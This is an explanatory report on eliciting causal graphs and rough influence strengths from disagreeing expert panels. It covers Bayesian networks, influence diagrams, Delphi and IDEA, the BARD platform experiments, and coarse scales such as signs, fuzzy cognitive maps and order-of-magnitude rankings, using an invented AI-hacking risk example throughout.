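# Eliciting causal models and rough influence strengths from expert groups that disagree

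## What experts are asked for when they build a causal model

Expert elicitation means collecting judgments from people who know a subject, in a form that can be used in a calculation, when measurements are scarce or missing. Conservation biologists use it to study threatened species, and climate researchers use it to study the melting of ice sheets. In most elicitations, experts estimate separate quantities, such as the number of animals on a reef. In some, they also judge which factors cause which others, and roughly how strongly. These judgments make up a causal model, which a decision analyst (someone who helps others choose under uncertainty) can use to compare the available actions.

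Forecasts alone do not allow that comparison. Knowing that smokers get lung cancer more often than other people helps predict who will fall ill, but it does not tell a non-smoker what would happen if she started. Heckerman and Shachter (2013) compare two explanations in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, which dates from 1994. If smoking causes lung cancer, starting to smoke raises her risk. If a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke, starting does not change her risk, even though smokers as a group still fall ill more often. In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) similarly argue that an official who wants to reduce prison violence or famine deaths needs a causal understanding of the situation, which probabilities alone do not provide.

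### Variables, arrows and tables

A variable is anything that can take one of several values, such as an event that happens or does not. Four yes-or-no variables are enough for an invented example:

- M: a capable hacking model (an AI system that finds and exploits flaws in software) is freely available.
- U: many criminal groups use it.
- D: defenders patch slowly, meaning that they take a long time to install repairs for known flaws.
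- I: an attack does over $1 billion of damage within a year.

The numbers attached to these variables below are also invented, but the structure is realistic. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks AI-assisted cyberattacks into steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, to support claims about yearly damage in dollars.

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. In the example, M has an arrow to U, and both U and D have arrows to I. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) adds that an arrow stands for a direct cause, and that directness is relative to the variables in the graph, which matters when several people draw the same system. Leaving out an arrow from M to I means that the model's availability causes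 damage only through the criminal groups that use it. A missing arrow commits an expert to more than a drawn one does, because it rules out any direct effect, while a drawn arrow allows an effect of almost any size.

Adding probabilities to a causal graph without loops gives a Bayesian network. Each variable gets a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. For I the table has four rows:

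| Many groups use the model (U) | Defenders patch slowly (D) | Probability of a billion-dollar attack (I) |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 20% |
| yes | no | 5% |
| no | yes | 4% |
| no | no | 1% |

Suppose M has a probability of 80% and D has a probability of 50%. U has a probability of 60% if the model is freely available and 10% if it is not, since some groups will buy or steal a copy. The probability of U is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%. Averaged over fast and slow patching, the chance of a billion-dollar attack is 12.5% when many groups use the model and 2.5% when few do, so the overall chance is 7.5%. The experts have to supply eight numbers for this network. Without the graph they would have to supply fifteen, one fewer than the sixteen combinations of four yes-or-no variables.

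The saving disappears when a variable has many direct causes, because each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the table. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) describes a network of about 30 variables for diagnosing root disorders in apple trees, built by questioning one plant pathologist. The tree's late-season growth, a variable with three causes, took eight judgments. Noisy-OR, a rule that computes the effect from one number per cause, would have cut that to four.

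### Adding the decision

An influence diagram is a causal graph that also includes decisions and the outcomes the decision maker cares about. It was developed because decision trees, which need a separate branch for every combination of choices and chance events, became too large. *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* dates its first use to 1973, in work on political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and the value of intelligence about them, which involved too many possible scenarios for a tree. The analysts wanted smaller trees and fewer probabilities to assess, and they found that the diagrams also helped them talk to experts and policymakers. Ronald Howard and James Matheson wrote the founding paper, which circulated for years as a 1981 technical report that readers had to track down, according to Horvitz (2005) in *From the Guest Editor*. The version later published in the journal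 *Decision Analysis*, Howard and Matheson (2005), *Influence Diagrams*, opens with the complaint that mathematical descriptions are a poor way to communicate with most people.

Arrows in those early diagrams did not have to mean causation. Heckerman and Shachter report that decision analysts avoided the notion, largely because nobody had defined it precisely, and they illustrate the problem with a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whether a person bets on heads or tails, so a diagram of probabilistic dependence needs no arrow from the bet to the win. Yet on any given toss, changing the bet changes whether the person wins. An analyst who collects arrows from experts therefore has to tell them whether an arrow means dependence or causation, and in this report it always means causation.

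In the example, the decision is whether to restrict release of the hacking model, and it has an arrow to M. If restriction lowers the probability of M from 80% to 30%, the probability of U falls from 50% to 25%, and that of a billion-dollar attack from 7.5% to 5%. If the damage is exactly $1 billion, the restriction saves $25 million a year on average, and someone who cares only about money should impose it if it costs less than that. The experts on hacking supply the 2.5 percentage points, but not the cost of the restriction or the list of things the decision maker could do instead. Shachter and Heckerman insist in *Why did they do that?* that a decision requires preferences and available alternatives as well as causal reasoning.

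### Observing and intervening

Observing a variable means learning its value while its usual causes are at work. Intervening on it means setting its value from outside, which removes the arrows that point into it and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, marks an intervention with the word "do". P(I | U = no) is the chance of a billion-dollar attack once an analyst has seen that few groups use the model, while P(I | do(U = no)) is the chance once somebody has stopped groups from using it.

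With release unrestricted, observing that few groups use the model is some evidence that it is not freely available, and the probability of M drops from 80% to 64%. If the police instead stop the groups, regardless of what they could have downloaded, their inactivity is not evidence about the model, and the probability of M stays at 80%. The chance of a billion-dollar attack is 2.5% in both cases, because in this graph M affects I only through U.

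That last equality can fail if an expert adds an arrow from M to I because lone hackers outside the criminal groups can also use the model. Suppose that with few groups active, the chance of such an attack is 6% if the model is available and 1% if it is not. If we observe that few groups use it now, the chance of an attack is 0.64 × 6% + 0.36 × 1%, or about 4.2%. If the police stop the groups from using it, the chance is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1%, or 5%. An analyst who used the observed figure to predict the effect of the police operation would overstate how much it reduces the risk.

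Real actions seldom change one variable without side effects. Shachter and Heckerman describe a patient who would like to set her disease to "false" without side effects but has to choose among treatments. A police operation would reach some groups and miss others, and the publicity might make defenders patch faster. So it is more useful to ask experts about an action somebody could really take, and to include its side effects in the causal model.

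### Asking a group

Delphi is the best-known procedure for questioning a panel. The experts answer separately and anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a form of Delphi that adds a discussion between the two rounds. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends about 10 to 20 participants, who first study and clarify the questions and give private estimates. They then see everyone's figures under code names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of why the figures differ. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically, usually with a plain average. The experts use the discussion to share evidence and settle what the words mean, and they don't have to agree at the end.

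For a quantity, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure she is that the truth lies between the two bounds. She gives the bounds first so that her best guess does not anchor them. For the probability of a single event, she gives only the bounds and the best guess. Since one expert may be 60% sure of her range and another 90%, the analyst rescales the ranges to a common confidence level before showing them to the group. If B is the best guess, L the lowest value, C the stated confidence and S the target level, the new lower bound is B − (B − L) × S/C, and the upper bound is calculated the same way. For example, an expert who puts the number of criminal groups using the model between 8 and 50, with a best guess of 20 and 60% confidence, gets a range of 4 to 60 at the 80% level.

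One of the guide's examples concerns crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one gave a best guess of 0.5 or lower, and the remaining guess was high enough to raise the average to 10.16. After the discussion, that expert and two others revised their answers, and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. This is a single question chosen to illustrate the method, but a fuller test also supports it. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found that pooled judgments were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and that the Delphi element removed ambiguities of language and further improved accuracy.

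These procedures protect numerical estimates from bias. But someone must first decide which numbers to ask for, and *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2021) points out that individual analysts usually choose a model's structure themselves, with no comparable safeguard against their own biases.

### Five ways to disagree

Two experts can disagree about what a variable means, which variables belong in a causal model, whether an arrow exists between two variables, which way it points, and how strong the influence is. An analyst needs to know the type of disagreement because she can average two probabilities but not two opposite arrows. There are also impossibility results for merging whole graphs.

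Experts first need to agree on what each variable means, because everything else they are asked for depends on it. If one expert puts M at 80% and another at 20%, the first may be counting any model the public can download, while the second counts only models that run on an ordinary laptop. Decision analysts guard against this with the clarity test, which Heckerman and Shachter describe. A variable passes if a clairvoyant who sees past, present and future could state its value. "Freely available" fails because she would have to ask what it covers. A version that passes might be "on 1 January, anyone can download, without payment or an identity check, a model that scores above a stated mark on a stated hacking test."

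Experts may also want different variables. In the example, one expert asks for a variable for automated defence (software that uses the same kind of model to find and repair flaws), while a colleague regards that as a detail of D. *Eliciting Model Structures* reports a real case from a workshop on Australian forest fires, where one group built its diagram around moisture and another around microclimate. Leaving out a variable can do serious harm. The same paper recounts that during the Covid-19 pandemic, British modellers advised shielding the vulnerable based on models that omitted agency staff who worked in several care homes.

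Experts who agree on the variables can still disagree about the arrows. An expert who thinks that a public hacking model frightens defenders into patching sooner will draw an arrow from M to D. On her view, restricting release slows patching, which offsets some of the 2.5 points. But some disagreements about arrows are really about variables. An expert with a separate variable for lone hackers draws an arrow from M to that variable and another from there to I. A colleague without that variable draws an arrow straight from M to I, though the two may believe exactly the same thing.

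Direction is the disagreement that forecasts hide best. Imagine an expert who thinks that criminal groups get hold of the model first and then leak it, so that the arrow runs from U to M. He puts U at 50%, and M at 96% if many groups use the model and 64% if few do. Every forecast then matches the original network, including the 7.5%. Graphs related in this way form what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a Markov equivalence class, and no quantity of observations of the four variables, taken while nobody intervenes, can tell them apart. A record of which came first could. For the decision the difference is total: on his graph restricting release does nothing to U, the chance of a billion-dollar attack stays at 7.5%, and the $25 million saving is zero. (If both arrows are right, a Bayesian network can hold them only as dated variables, with use this year leading to availability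 next year.)

Finally, experts who accept the same graph can differ about strength. One thinks that widespread criminal use raises the chance of a billion-dollar attack from 2.5% to 12.5%, and another thinks it raises the chance from 2.5% to 3.5%. The restriction is worth $25 million a year by the first estimate and $2.5 million by the second. Experts also need to state the scale they use for strength, because whether they agree can depend on it. A third expert, who thinks the chance rises from 0.25% to 1.25%, agrees with the first that it rises fivefold and with the second that it rises by one percentage point.

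## How a group draws the causal graph

Experts cannot say how strong an influence is until they have settled which variables the model contains and which arrows join them. Wilkerson and Smith (2018), in *Customised Structural Elicitation*, give two further reasons for starting with the graph: collecting probabilities takes a lot of the experts' time, and experts usually feel surer about a problem's structure than about their numbers.

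In a small Australian trial, described in *Delphi Elicitation for Strategic Risk Assessment*, Nicholson, Mascaro and colleagues (2016) asked eight health experts what influences whether a migrant to Australia will have tuberculosis three to five years later. Seven of the experts came from one Melbourne hospital. The researchers wanted a model that would help officials decide which migrants to test and treat. The experts answered online in two rounds, working alone in the first and seeing each other's answers in the second.

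### Choosing the variables

Whoever commissions the causal model first has to say which decision it should inform and what period it should cover. In the hacking example, the decision is whether to restrict release of the hacking model, and the period is one year. The period can determine whether an arrow belongs in the graph. Suppose an expert thinks a public hacking model will push software firms to rewrite their oldest code, but the rewriting will take five years. She should include this influence in a graph about the next decade's attacks but not in one about next year's.

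The group then starts from the outcome and works back to what affects it. How finely to divide the causes depends on what the decision maker could change. Wilkerson and Smith take their main example from meetings about food insecurity in the United States, meaning that families cannot reliably get enough to eat. The graph needs only one variable for government benefits if officials can only raise them all together, but free school meals need their own variable if officials could expand them separately.

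Each variable also has to pass the clairvoyant's clarity test. D, "defenders patch slowly", fails, but it would pass if reworded as "On 1 January, more than half the servers in a specified sample lack a specified patch released over 30 days earlier", which an outsider could check. A variable's possible values have to cover every case without overlapping, and the experts have to know what those values are. In the tuberculosis trial, the result of a blood test could be positive, negative or "no result", the last for migrants who never took the test. Several experts answered that the decision to test does not influence the result, seemingly because they overlooked the third value. Their votes kept this obvious arrow out of the combined graph, and the modellers put it back by hand.

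Applying the clarity test too early may narrow the list of variables. Wilkerson and Smith warn that expert groups tend to think only of quantities that somebody already measures, whereas people who know food insecurity first-hand may name causes such as personal trauma. It is safer to collect candidate variables in the experts' own words and define them afterwards.

### Asking for the arrows

The tuberculosis experts practised on a toy problem about a wet lawn, with rain, a sprinkler, dog tracks and a guest who slips. The problem required no expertise, so a wrong answer meant that an expert had misunderstood the question. The website showed the right answers immediately.

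Each expert then worked alone on the real problem. An expert can draw arrows on a blank canvas or answer "Does X influence Y?" for every ordered pair of variables. Going pair by pair makes it harder to overlook an arrow, but n variables require n × (n − 1) questions, which is 12 for the hacking example and 56 for the eight variables in the tuberculosis trial. The researchers cut the 56 to 34 by sorting the variables into four stages (background, current disease and tests, treatment, future disease) and dropping every question about whether a variable in a later stage influences one in an earlier stage.

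The question "Does X influence Y?" is still too broad, because an arrow stands for a direct cause. An expert who believes that a free hacking model does damage only through the criminal groups that use it will truthfully say that M influences I. If the analyst then draws an arrow from M to I, she risks counting the same influence twice. To avoid this, she can ask whether M would still influence I if the variables in between stayed fixed: "Suppose the number of groups using the model could not change. Would making it freely available still change the chance of a billion-dollar attack?" If the expert says no, the arrow does not belong in the graph. If he says yes, the analyst should ask how, since he may have in mind a variable nobody has listed, such as lone hackers.

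Wilkerson and Smith recommend checking every missing arrow with the experts, because people without statistical training do not naturally see what a missing arrow rules out. In the food example, the modeller would ask whether a neighbourhood's disposable income helps predict its long-term health once its level of food insecurity is known, and whether income helps predict benefits. The second question might remind an expert that income determines who is eligible, in which case the graph needs another arrow.

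Both questions are about what an expert would learn, and that wording can mislead when the graph is causal. For example, an international crisis that is missing from the graph might both draw more criminal groups to the hacking model and make any attack more damaging. If many groups use the model even though it is not freely available, a crisis is probably under way, so a large attack is more likely. The expert therefore learns something about I from M even when she already knows U, although M has no direct effect on I. The analyst avoids a false arrow from M to I by asking what would happen if somebody held U fixed and changed M.

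Imagined interventions also settle the direction of an arrow. The analyst asks whether changing X would change Y, and then whether changing Y would change X. Curing a patient can change her later blood tests, but altering the laboratory report would not cure her, so the arrow runs from the disease to the result. Model builders often draw such arrows backwards, because doctors reason from the result to the disease. The tuberculosis panel as a whole did not make this mistake. In the hacking example, the analyst would ask whether the model would become harder to get if the police stopped the groups. The expert who thinks that the groups leak it would say yes, and the analyst would discover an arrow from U to M that his forecasts could never have revealed.

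The same test also identifies arrows that record only an association. The tuberculosis panel drew an arrow from a migrant's region of origin to having a relative with active tuberculosis. But changing where the migrant came from, while leaving the family where it was, would not change the relative's health. Nicholson and colleagues defend the arrow as a stand-in for common causes that the model omits, such as families living close together. The arrow does no harm when the model is used only to predict who is ill, but the analyst should label it as an association so that nobody later reads it as a cause.

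Sometimes two variables influence each other. Food insecurity damages health, and one advocate in Wilkerson and Smith's example observes that chronic illness and medical bills leave families with less money for food. The arrows then run in a circle from income to food insecurity to health and back to income. A Bayesian network cannot contain a circle, so it needs separate variables for each year. This year's income affects this year's food insecurity and health, and this year's health affects next year's income. This requires a second copy of each variable and more strengths to estimate, so Wilkerson and Smith would do it only where change over time is crucial to the experts' account. The modeller could instead ignore health's effect on income, or join the two with a line that has no arrowhead, which requires a different type of graph with its own rules.

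### Comparing and revising

After the first round, the facilitator tells the experts where their answers differ. In the tuberculosis trial, the experts received a summary of the most interesting differences by email and could then read everyone's answers and comments under code names. Several had written that blood tests are less reliable in the young and the old. After reading this, one expert who had denied that age influences the result changed the answer, and another kept it with less confidence. A count of votes alone would not have shown them this reason. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, propose that the facilitator draw out panellists' detailed reasoning and show it to the others, because it gives the best clues to the truth.

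The modellers kept an arrow if the yes votes exceeded the no votes by at least three. They then asked the experts for probabilities. Once the model was finished, they asked the experts how plausible various scenarios from it were.

### BARD

BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) is a web platform on which a group builds a whole Bayesian network and writes a report based on it. A team led from Monash University in Australia developed it with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, which wanted analysts to write better-reasoned reports. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into six steps and illustrates them with a training problem about a swimmer who fails a drug test and blames a medicine.

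The members work in six steps and can return to an earlier one at any time. First, they list the hypotheses (the swimmer cheated, or she did not) and the evidence. They then turn these into variables, draw the arrows, and fill in the conditional probability tables, using percentages or fixed phrases such as "very likely", which means 80% to 95%. Next, they enter evidence and see how the network's probabilities change. The probability that the swimmer cheated is 32% after one positive sample and 96% after two, then falls to 49% once they enter that she took the medicine. Finally, they write the report, using a template and some sentences that the software generates from the network.

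In each step, a member must work alone and publish an attempt before seeing anyone else's. After that, she can open the other members' graphs, try out scenarios on them, copy parts into her own and argue about them in a forum for that step. Real names stay hidden, but each member keeps one pseudonym throughout, so the others can follow her reasoning from step to step. She can send private messages only to the facilitator.

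The facilitator assembles a group version of each step. Only he can edit it, and members can see it once they have published their own work. He should encourage members to resolve their disagreements themselves, but he makes the final decision. He may combine several members' work or adopt one member's work in full. Members can also rate the reports from 1 to 10, and a group can submit the highest-rated individual network or report instead of the facilitator's version.

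In a traditional Delphi, the facilitator collects the answers and everyone waits for the next round. The developers found that this took far too long with six steps, so BARD lets members move on when they like and read each other's work directly. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that this may bring back some of the social biases that Delphi is supposed to prevent. The 2020 version had no symbols for decisions or for how much the outcomes matter, so a group could use it to build a Bayesian network but not an influence diagram.

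### What the BARD experiments found

The developers and their colleagues tested the parts of BARD separately and together. In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020) gave 29 people the software without its group features. Another 30 worked in blank Word documents after general training in reasoning about probability. Everyone had two and a half hours for each of three problems. One problem, Kernel Error, involves what psychologists call explaining away. If either rain or a sprinkler must have wet a lawn, learning that it rained should lower the probability that the sprinkler was on, and people make this adjustment badly. The software users earned 48% of the available marks, compared with 32% for the others. On the questions that explicitly asked for an answer, excluding marks for explanation, the scores were 48% and 20%.

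Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) ran the main test of the complete system over five weeks and reported it in *Individuals vs. BARD*. They randomly assigned 198 people to 25 teams using BARD and 58 people to work alone with Google's office software and some pen-and-paper methods for calculating probabilities. About half of each group dropped out. Markers awarded points for correct answers and for specific observations that a good justification should contain.

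| Task | Points available | Mean score, BARD teams | Mean score, individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 13 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 18 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 16 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 5.4 | 3.0 |

Across the three problems, the teams' advantage was between 1.4 and 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores, which is very large. But the teams had both the software and each other, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that groups sharing ordinary documents would have outperformed the BARD teams, but they had no such groups to compare. In the earlier experiment, people who used BARD alone earned a larger share of the marks than the teams did, 48% to 41%, but they worked under exam conditions with cash bonuses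 for high scores, so this is not a fair test of teamwork either.

*Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*, by Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues, reports scores for the graphs themselves, which neither of the previous experiments did. People with a little training drew graphs for two problems, rated six other graphs for each on a seven-point scale, and revised their own if they wished. The researchers scored the graphs against a model answer. The revised graphs scored higher than the first attempts, and the top-rated graphs scored higher still. Rating was also quicker than revising, so the researchers recommend both. According to Korb and colleagues, the participants thought the six graphs came from their own group, but the researchers had collected them from earlier participants and selected which ones to show. Members of a real panel might see worse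 ones. The participants also picked their variables from a supplied list.

All these problems had known solutions. In the two experiments that used whole networks, the problem texts also supplied the probabilities, so participants had to turn a written description into a graph and calculate from it. A panel on AI-assisted hacking has no such description and no known solution. Its members must judge from their own knowledge whether a public hacking model makes defenders patch faster. The experiments are good evidence that BARD helps beginners reason correctly from what they have been told, but they did not test whether it leads experts who disagree about the world to the right graph. Korb and colleagues want the next experiments to use problems in which participants estimate the probabilities themselves.

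### Starting from ordinary language

Everyone who uses BARD draws a Bayesian network, because the software accepts nothing else. Wilkerson and Smith would choose the type of graph only after the experts have described the problem in ordinary language. The modeller listens for what kind of thing they are describing, then picks a type of graph that matches the description and can have probabilities added later.

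If the experts in the food example talk about the rates of benefit use, income, food insecurity and ill health in a neighbourhood at one time, a Bayesian network suits their description. They might instead say that yearly swings in income drive yearly swings in food insecurity. Each variable is then a series of values over time, and the number on an arrow measures how far one series moves with another. For other problems, a modeller might use an event tree, in which each branch is a different sequence of events. The right model can also depend on whether the experts are thinking about a single household or a whole neighbourhood, since the causes of food insecurity may differ between the two.

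Wilkerson and Smith mainly argue that choosing a type of graph in advance can misrepresent what the experts believe. A modeller committed to a Bayesian network without dates would have to discard the remark about medical bills, however important the experts thought it was, because it would create a loop in the graph. Checking the structure in plain words before collecting numbers also keeps the probabilities consistent with the beliefs that experts hold most firmly. Wilkerson and Smith's examples, simplified from real projects, show that different descriptions call for different graphs. Showing that the resulting models lead to better decisions would require a comparison with panels that started from a Bayesian network.

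Wilkerson and Smith concede that inventing a new type of graph takes a lot of work and some mathematical skill, though a modeller can often use an existing one. In a group, if one expert's account becomes an event tree and another's a Bayesian network, nobody can compare them arrow by arrow. A sensible compromise is to hear every expert in ordinary language first and then choose one type of graph for the whole panel.

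### Whether another group would draw the same graph

If these procedures capture knowledge about the world, separate panels with the same knowledge should draw similar graphs. Researchers often measure similarity by edit distance, the number of arrows that must be added, deleted or reversed to turn one graph into the other. Two graphs can be close by this measure and still support opposite decisions. In the hacking example, an expert who adds an arrow from M to D produces a graph at distance 1 from the original, and so does the expert who reverses the arrow between M and U. The added arrow only reduces the saving from restricting release, but on the graph with the reversed arrow, restricting release saves nothing.

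Before the tuberculosis trial began, one of the researchers had nearly finished a larger model of the same problem, built with experts in the usual way. The team removed the extra variables from that model and compared it with the panel's graph. The edit distance was 8, and the graphs had 12 arrows on average. None of the differences was a reversed arrow.

The researchers then set aside five of the eight differences. Two were arrows that nobody would have drawn directly, left behind when a variable for refugee status was removed from the larger model. Two involved the decision to treat, which the models handled differently, and the fifth was the misunderstood arrow to the blood test result. That left a distance of 3 between models that averaged 10.5 arrows. But the researchers chose these five after seeing the differences, so 8 is the more cautious figure. In both models, the chance that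 a migrant currently has no tuberculosis was about 89%, but the chance of a latent (dormant) infection three to five years later was 16% in the larger model and 6% in the panel's model.

Independent groups would probably agree less than even the distance of 8 suggests, because one of the researchers worked on both models and the panel's variables came from the earlier one. A stronger test would give the same problem to several panels with no contact between them and let each choose its own variables. In the forest-fire workshop, one group built its diagram around moisture and another around microclimate, which suggests that panels could differ in their choice of variables before anyone drew an arrow. The BARD experiments do not show how well panels agree, because the researchers compared the graphs only with a model answer.

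### How the facilitator shapes the list

A facilitator or modeller has the most influence when choosing the variables, before anyone draws an arrow. In the tuberculosis trial, the modellers chose eight variables with the help of one expert and asked the panel only about those. They left out refugee status, which in the larger model influenced both current and future tuberculosis. No expert could therefore draw an arrow from it, and the researchers admit that the panel may have missed a real connection as a result.

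A modeller who starts without a list still steers the conversation. Wilkerson and Smith make her responsible for moving the experts from particular stories to general causes, although they note that such stories often reveal causes that everyone else has overlooked. She also decides how much detail to keep. In BARD, the facilitator makes the final decision on the group's graph and can write to each member without the others seeing. In the main experiment, the facilitator was the team member who had scored highest on a short quiz among those willing to do the job. Korb and colleagues did not give the same team's work to different facilitators, so their results do not show how much the choice of facilitator matters.

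BARD has some safeguards. Members propose their own variables before they see anyone else's, and the software prompts them to record a reason for each one. Facilitators are trained to build the group version from members' contributions without adding their own ideas. Members can inspect that version and object to it in the forum. If the facilitator doesn't submit a report, the software submits the one with the best ratings, or the longest if too few members have rated any. It did this for 23 of the 114 reports in the main experiment. These measures help only if members have time to check the group's version against their own. Before the group starts on the arrows, an analyst can make that easier by circulating a list of every proposed variable, with her reason for each one she merged or left out.

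## Rough influence strengths and what the roughness costs

Once a group has settled its causal graph, the analyst needs to know how strong each influence is. Many experts who are reluctant to state a probability will readily call one influence strong and another weak. Druzdzel and van der Gaag (2013), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, describe the information usually available as a mix of a few exact figures, some upper and lower limits, comparisons, orders of magnitude, and the direction of an influence. An analyst can calculate with any of these, and with words such as "strong" once they have a scale, but rough answers are too imprecise to settle some decisions.

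### What "strong" can mean

Of 10,000 hypothetical firms, 8,000 patch their software slowly. A criminal group has singled out 100 of the 10,000, without regard to how fast they patch. A firm with neither problem has a 1% chance of a break-in within a year. Slow patching adds 10 percentage points to that chance, and being singled out adds 20. On average, 920 of the firms will have a break-in that year.

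| | Being singled out | Patching slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break-in without it | 9% | 1.2% |
| Chance of a break-in with it | 29% | 11.2% |
| Difference | 20 points | 10 points |
| Ratio | about 3 | about 9 |
| Share of all break-ins that removing it would prevent | 2% | 87% |

An expert who thinks of strength as a difference in probability will say that being singled out is the stronger influence, while one who thinks of it as a ratio, or as the share of break-ins a cause accounts for, will say that slow patching is. They could disagree about this even if they believed the same things about the firms. The share also depends on how common a cause is. If most firms began to patch quickly, slow patching would account for far fewer break-ins, although it would be just as dangerous to each firm that still did it.

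The right scale depends on the calculation. To value a restriction on the hacking model, the analyst needs differences, because the saving is the fall in the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage. A doctor who reasons back from a symptom to a disease needs the ratio of the symptom's probability with the disease to its probability without it. The question should state the scale, as in "By how many percentage points would this raise the chance?"

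Even then, one number may not describe an arrow. In the first section's table, widespread criminal use of the model raises the chance of a billion-dollar attack from 1% to 5% if defenders patch quickly, and from 4% to 20% if they patch slowly. An expert with these beliefs can answer a question about ratios with a single figure, because the chance rises fivefold in both cases. If the analyst asks about percentage points, the expert has to give two figures, 4 points for quick patching and 16 for slow.

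### Signs, weights and ranks

The roughest scale has only a plus and a minus. It is used in qualitative probabilistic networks, which are Bayesian networks with signs in place of numbers. As Druzdzel and van der Gaag define it, a positive influence means that a higher value of the cause makes higher values of the effect more likely, whatever the values of the effect's other causes. Experts can also give a sign to the synergy between two causes, which is positive if their joint influence is larger than the sum of their separate influences and negative if it is smaller. For example, using a condom reduces the influence of sexual intercourse on the chance of HIV infection, so the synergy between them is negative.

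Experts can easily give the sign of each influence, but signs are enough only when every path from an action to the outcome has the same sign. If a public hacking model both helps criminal groups and frightens defenders into patching sooner, the signs alone do not show whether restricting its release does good or harm overall. Most policies that need an analyst have conflicting effects like these, if only because they cost money.

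Druzdzel and van der Gaag propose a way to combine signs and numbers. They translate every statement an expert is willing to make into an equation or inequality that rules out some of the possible sets of probabilities. In their HIV example, the sign on needle sharing yields four inequalities about the chance of infection, and an official statistic adds an equation. They treat the remaining possibilities as equally likely and calculate a spread for each number the network needs. Experts don't have to answer questions they find artificial, but the spread depends partly on the assumption of equal likelihood, which no expert has made.

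A fuzzy cognitive map has a weight between -1 and 1 on each arrow, and it allows loops. *The Agentic Leash* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2026) defines the weight as the degree to which one variable causes another. Each variable has a level between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present). At each step, the analyst finds a variable's next level by multiplying the current level of each of its causes by the weight on the connecting arrow, adding the results, and converting the sum to a level between 0 and 1.

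Suppose that the hacking model stays freely available and pushes criminal use up with a weight of 0.5. Criminal use pushes defenders' efforts up with a weight of 0.7, and those efforts push criminal use down with a weight of -0.7. In the simplest version, a variable is on if the sum of its weighted inputs is above zero and off otherwise. If criminal groups start using the model while the defenders are idle, the defenders respond at the next step, the groups then stop, the defenders relax, and the groups return. This four-step cycle then repeats. Changing the -0.7 to -0.6 leaves the cycle the same, but at -0.4 the groups never stop, because the defenders' push is now weaker than the model's.

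So the weights in such a map can be very rough without changing the result, as long as none of them crosses a threshold. Panda and colleagues used a language model to build maps from a newspaper article about AI by Henry Kissinger and others. For a passage on AI's false statements, the software's map and a human's had different numbers of variables and arrows, but both settled into the same cycle. No one had checked either map as a forecast, so the match shows only that the broad pattern stayed the same when the details changed. The weights have no unit and a step has no fixed length, so no analyst could get the $25 million saving from a map like this.

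Cross-impact matrices have a similar limitation. The analyst lists the variables along both the rows and the columns of a table, and the experts score in each cell how far the row promotes or hinders the column, often from -3 to +3. In one common version, the analyst then looks for coherent scenarios, which are combinations of values where no variable would get more support from the rest if it took a different value. But a coherent scenario can still be very unlikely, and the analyst can't tell from the scores which ones are.

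Ranked nodes produce probabilities from ordered categories and weights. The experts describe each variable in categories such as "very low" to "very high", which the software treats as equal slices of a scale from 0 to 1. They then give each cause a weight. The effect's most likely position is the weighted average of its causes, with a spread for uncertainty. This takes far fewer numbers than filling in a full probability table. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) gives the size of a full table as the product of the numbers of values of all the causes, multiplied by one less than the number of values of the effect. With five causes and five categories for every variable, a full table needs 5⁵ × 4, or 12,500 numbers, while ranked nodes need five weights and a spread.

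A category such as "high" criminal use is too vague to pass the clairvoyant's clarity test, so two experts can choose it for quite different situations. Taking a plain average of the causes also misrepresents a cause that is sufficient by itself, because four others at "very low" will pull the effect down however high that one is. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* describes a compromise in which experts give relative weights and also state the effect's full probability distribution for a few combinations of causes. This ties the weights to probabilities that could turn out right or wrong.

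### Powers of ten

Categories of equal width are no use for rare events. When Henrion built his network for diseased apple trees, the plant pathologist first described each probability with a phrase such as "unlikely" and then usually picked a number from a list of thirteen. The smallest nonzero number was 0.01. That is adequate for root rot, but an expert on catastrophes may need to distinguish one chance in a thousand from one in a million.

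Kappa rankings do this with whole numbers. On a scale of powers of ten, rank 0 covers probabilities above 10%, rank 1 covers those above 1% and up to 10%, rank 2 covers those above 0.1% and up to 1%, and so on. To multiply probabilities along a chain, the analyst adds the ranks. If an event can happen in several ways, it takes the rank of the most likely one, because the others are negligible by comparison.

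*Order-of-Magnitude Influence Diagrams* (Marinescu and Wilson, 2012) extends this arithmetic to decisions by ranking gains and losses as well. The test case is a textbook problem in which a prospector can pay for a seismic test before deciding whether to drill for oil. With exact numbers, the best plan is to buy the test and drill only if the result is promising, for an average gain of 42.75. With powers of ten, that plan ties with drilling without a test, whose exact average gain is only 20. With powers of a thousand, all 128 possible plans tie.

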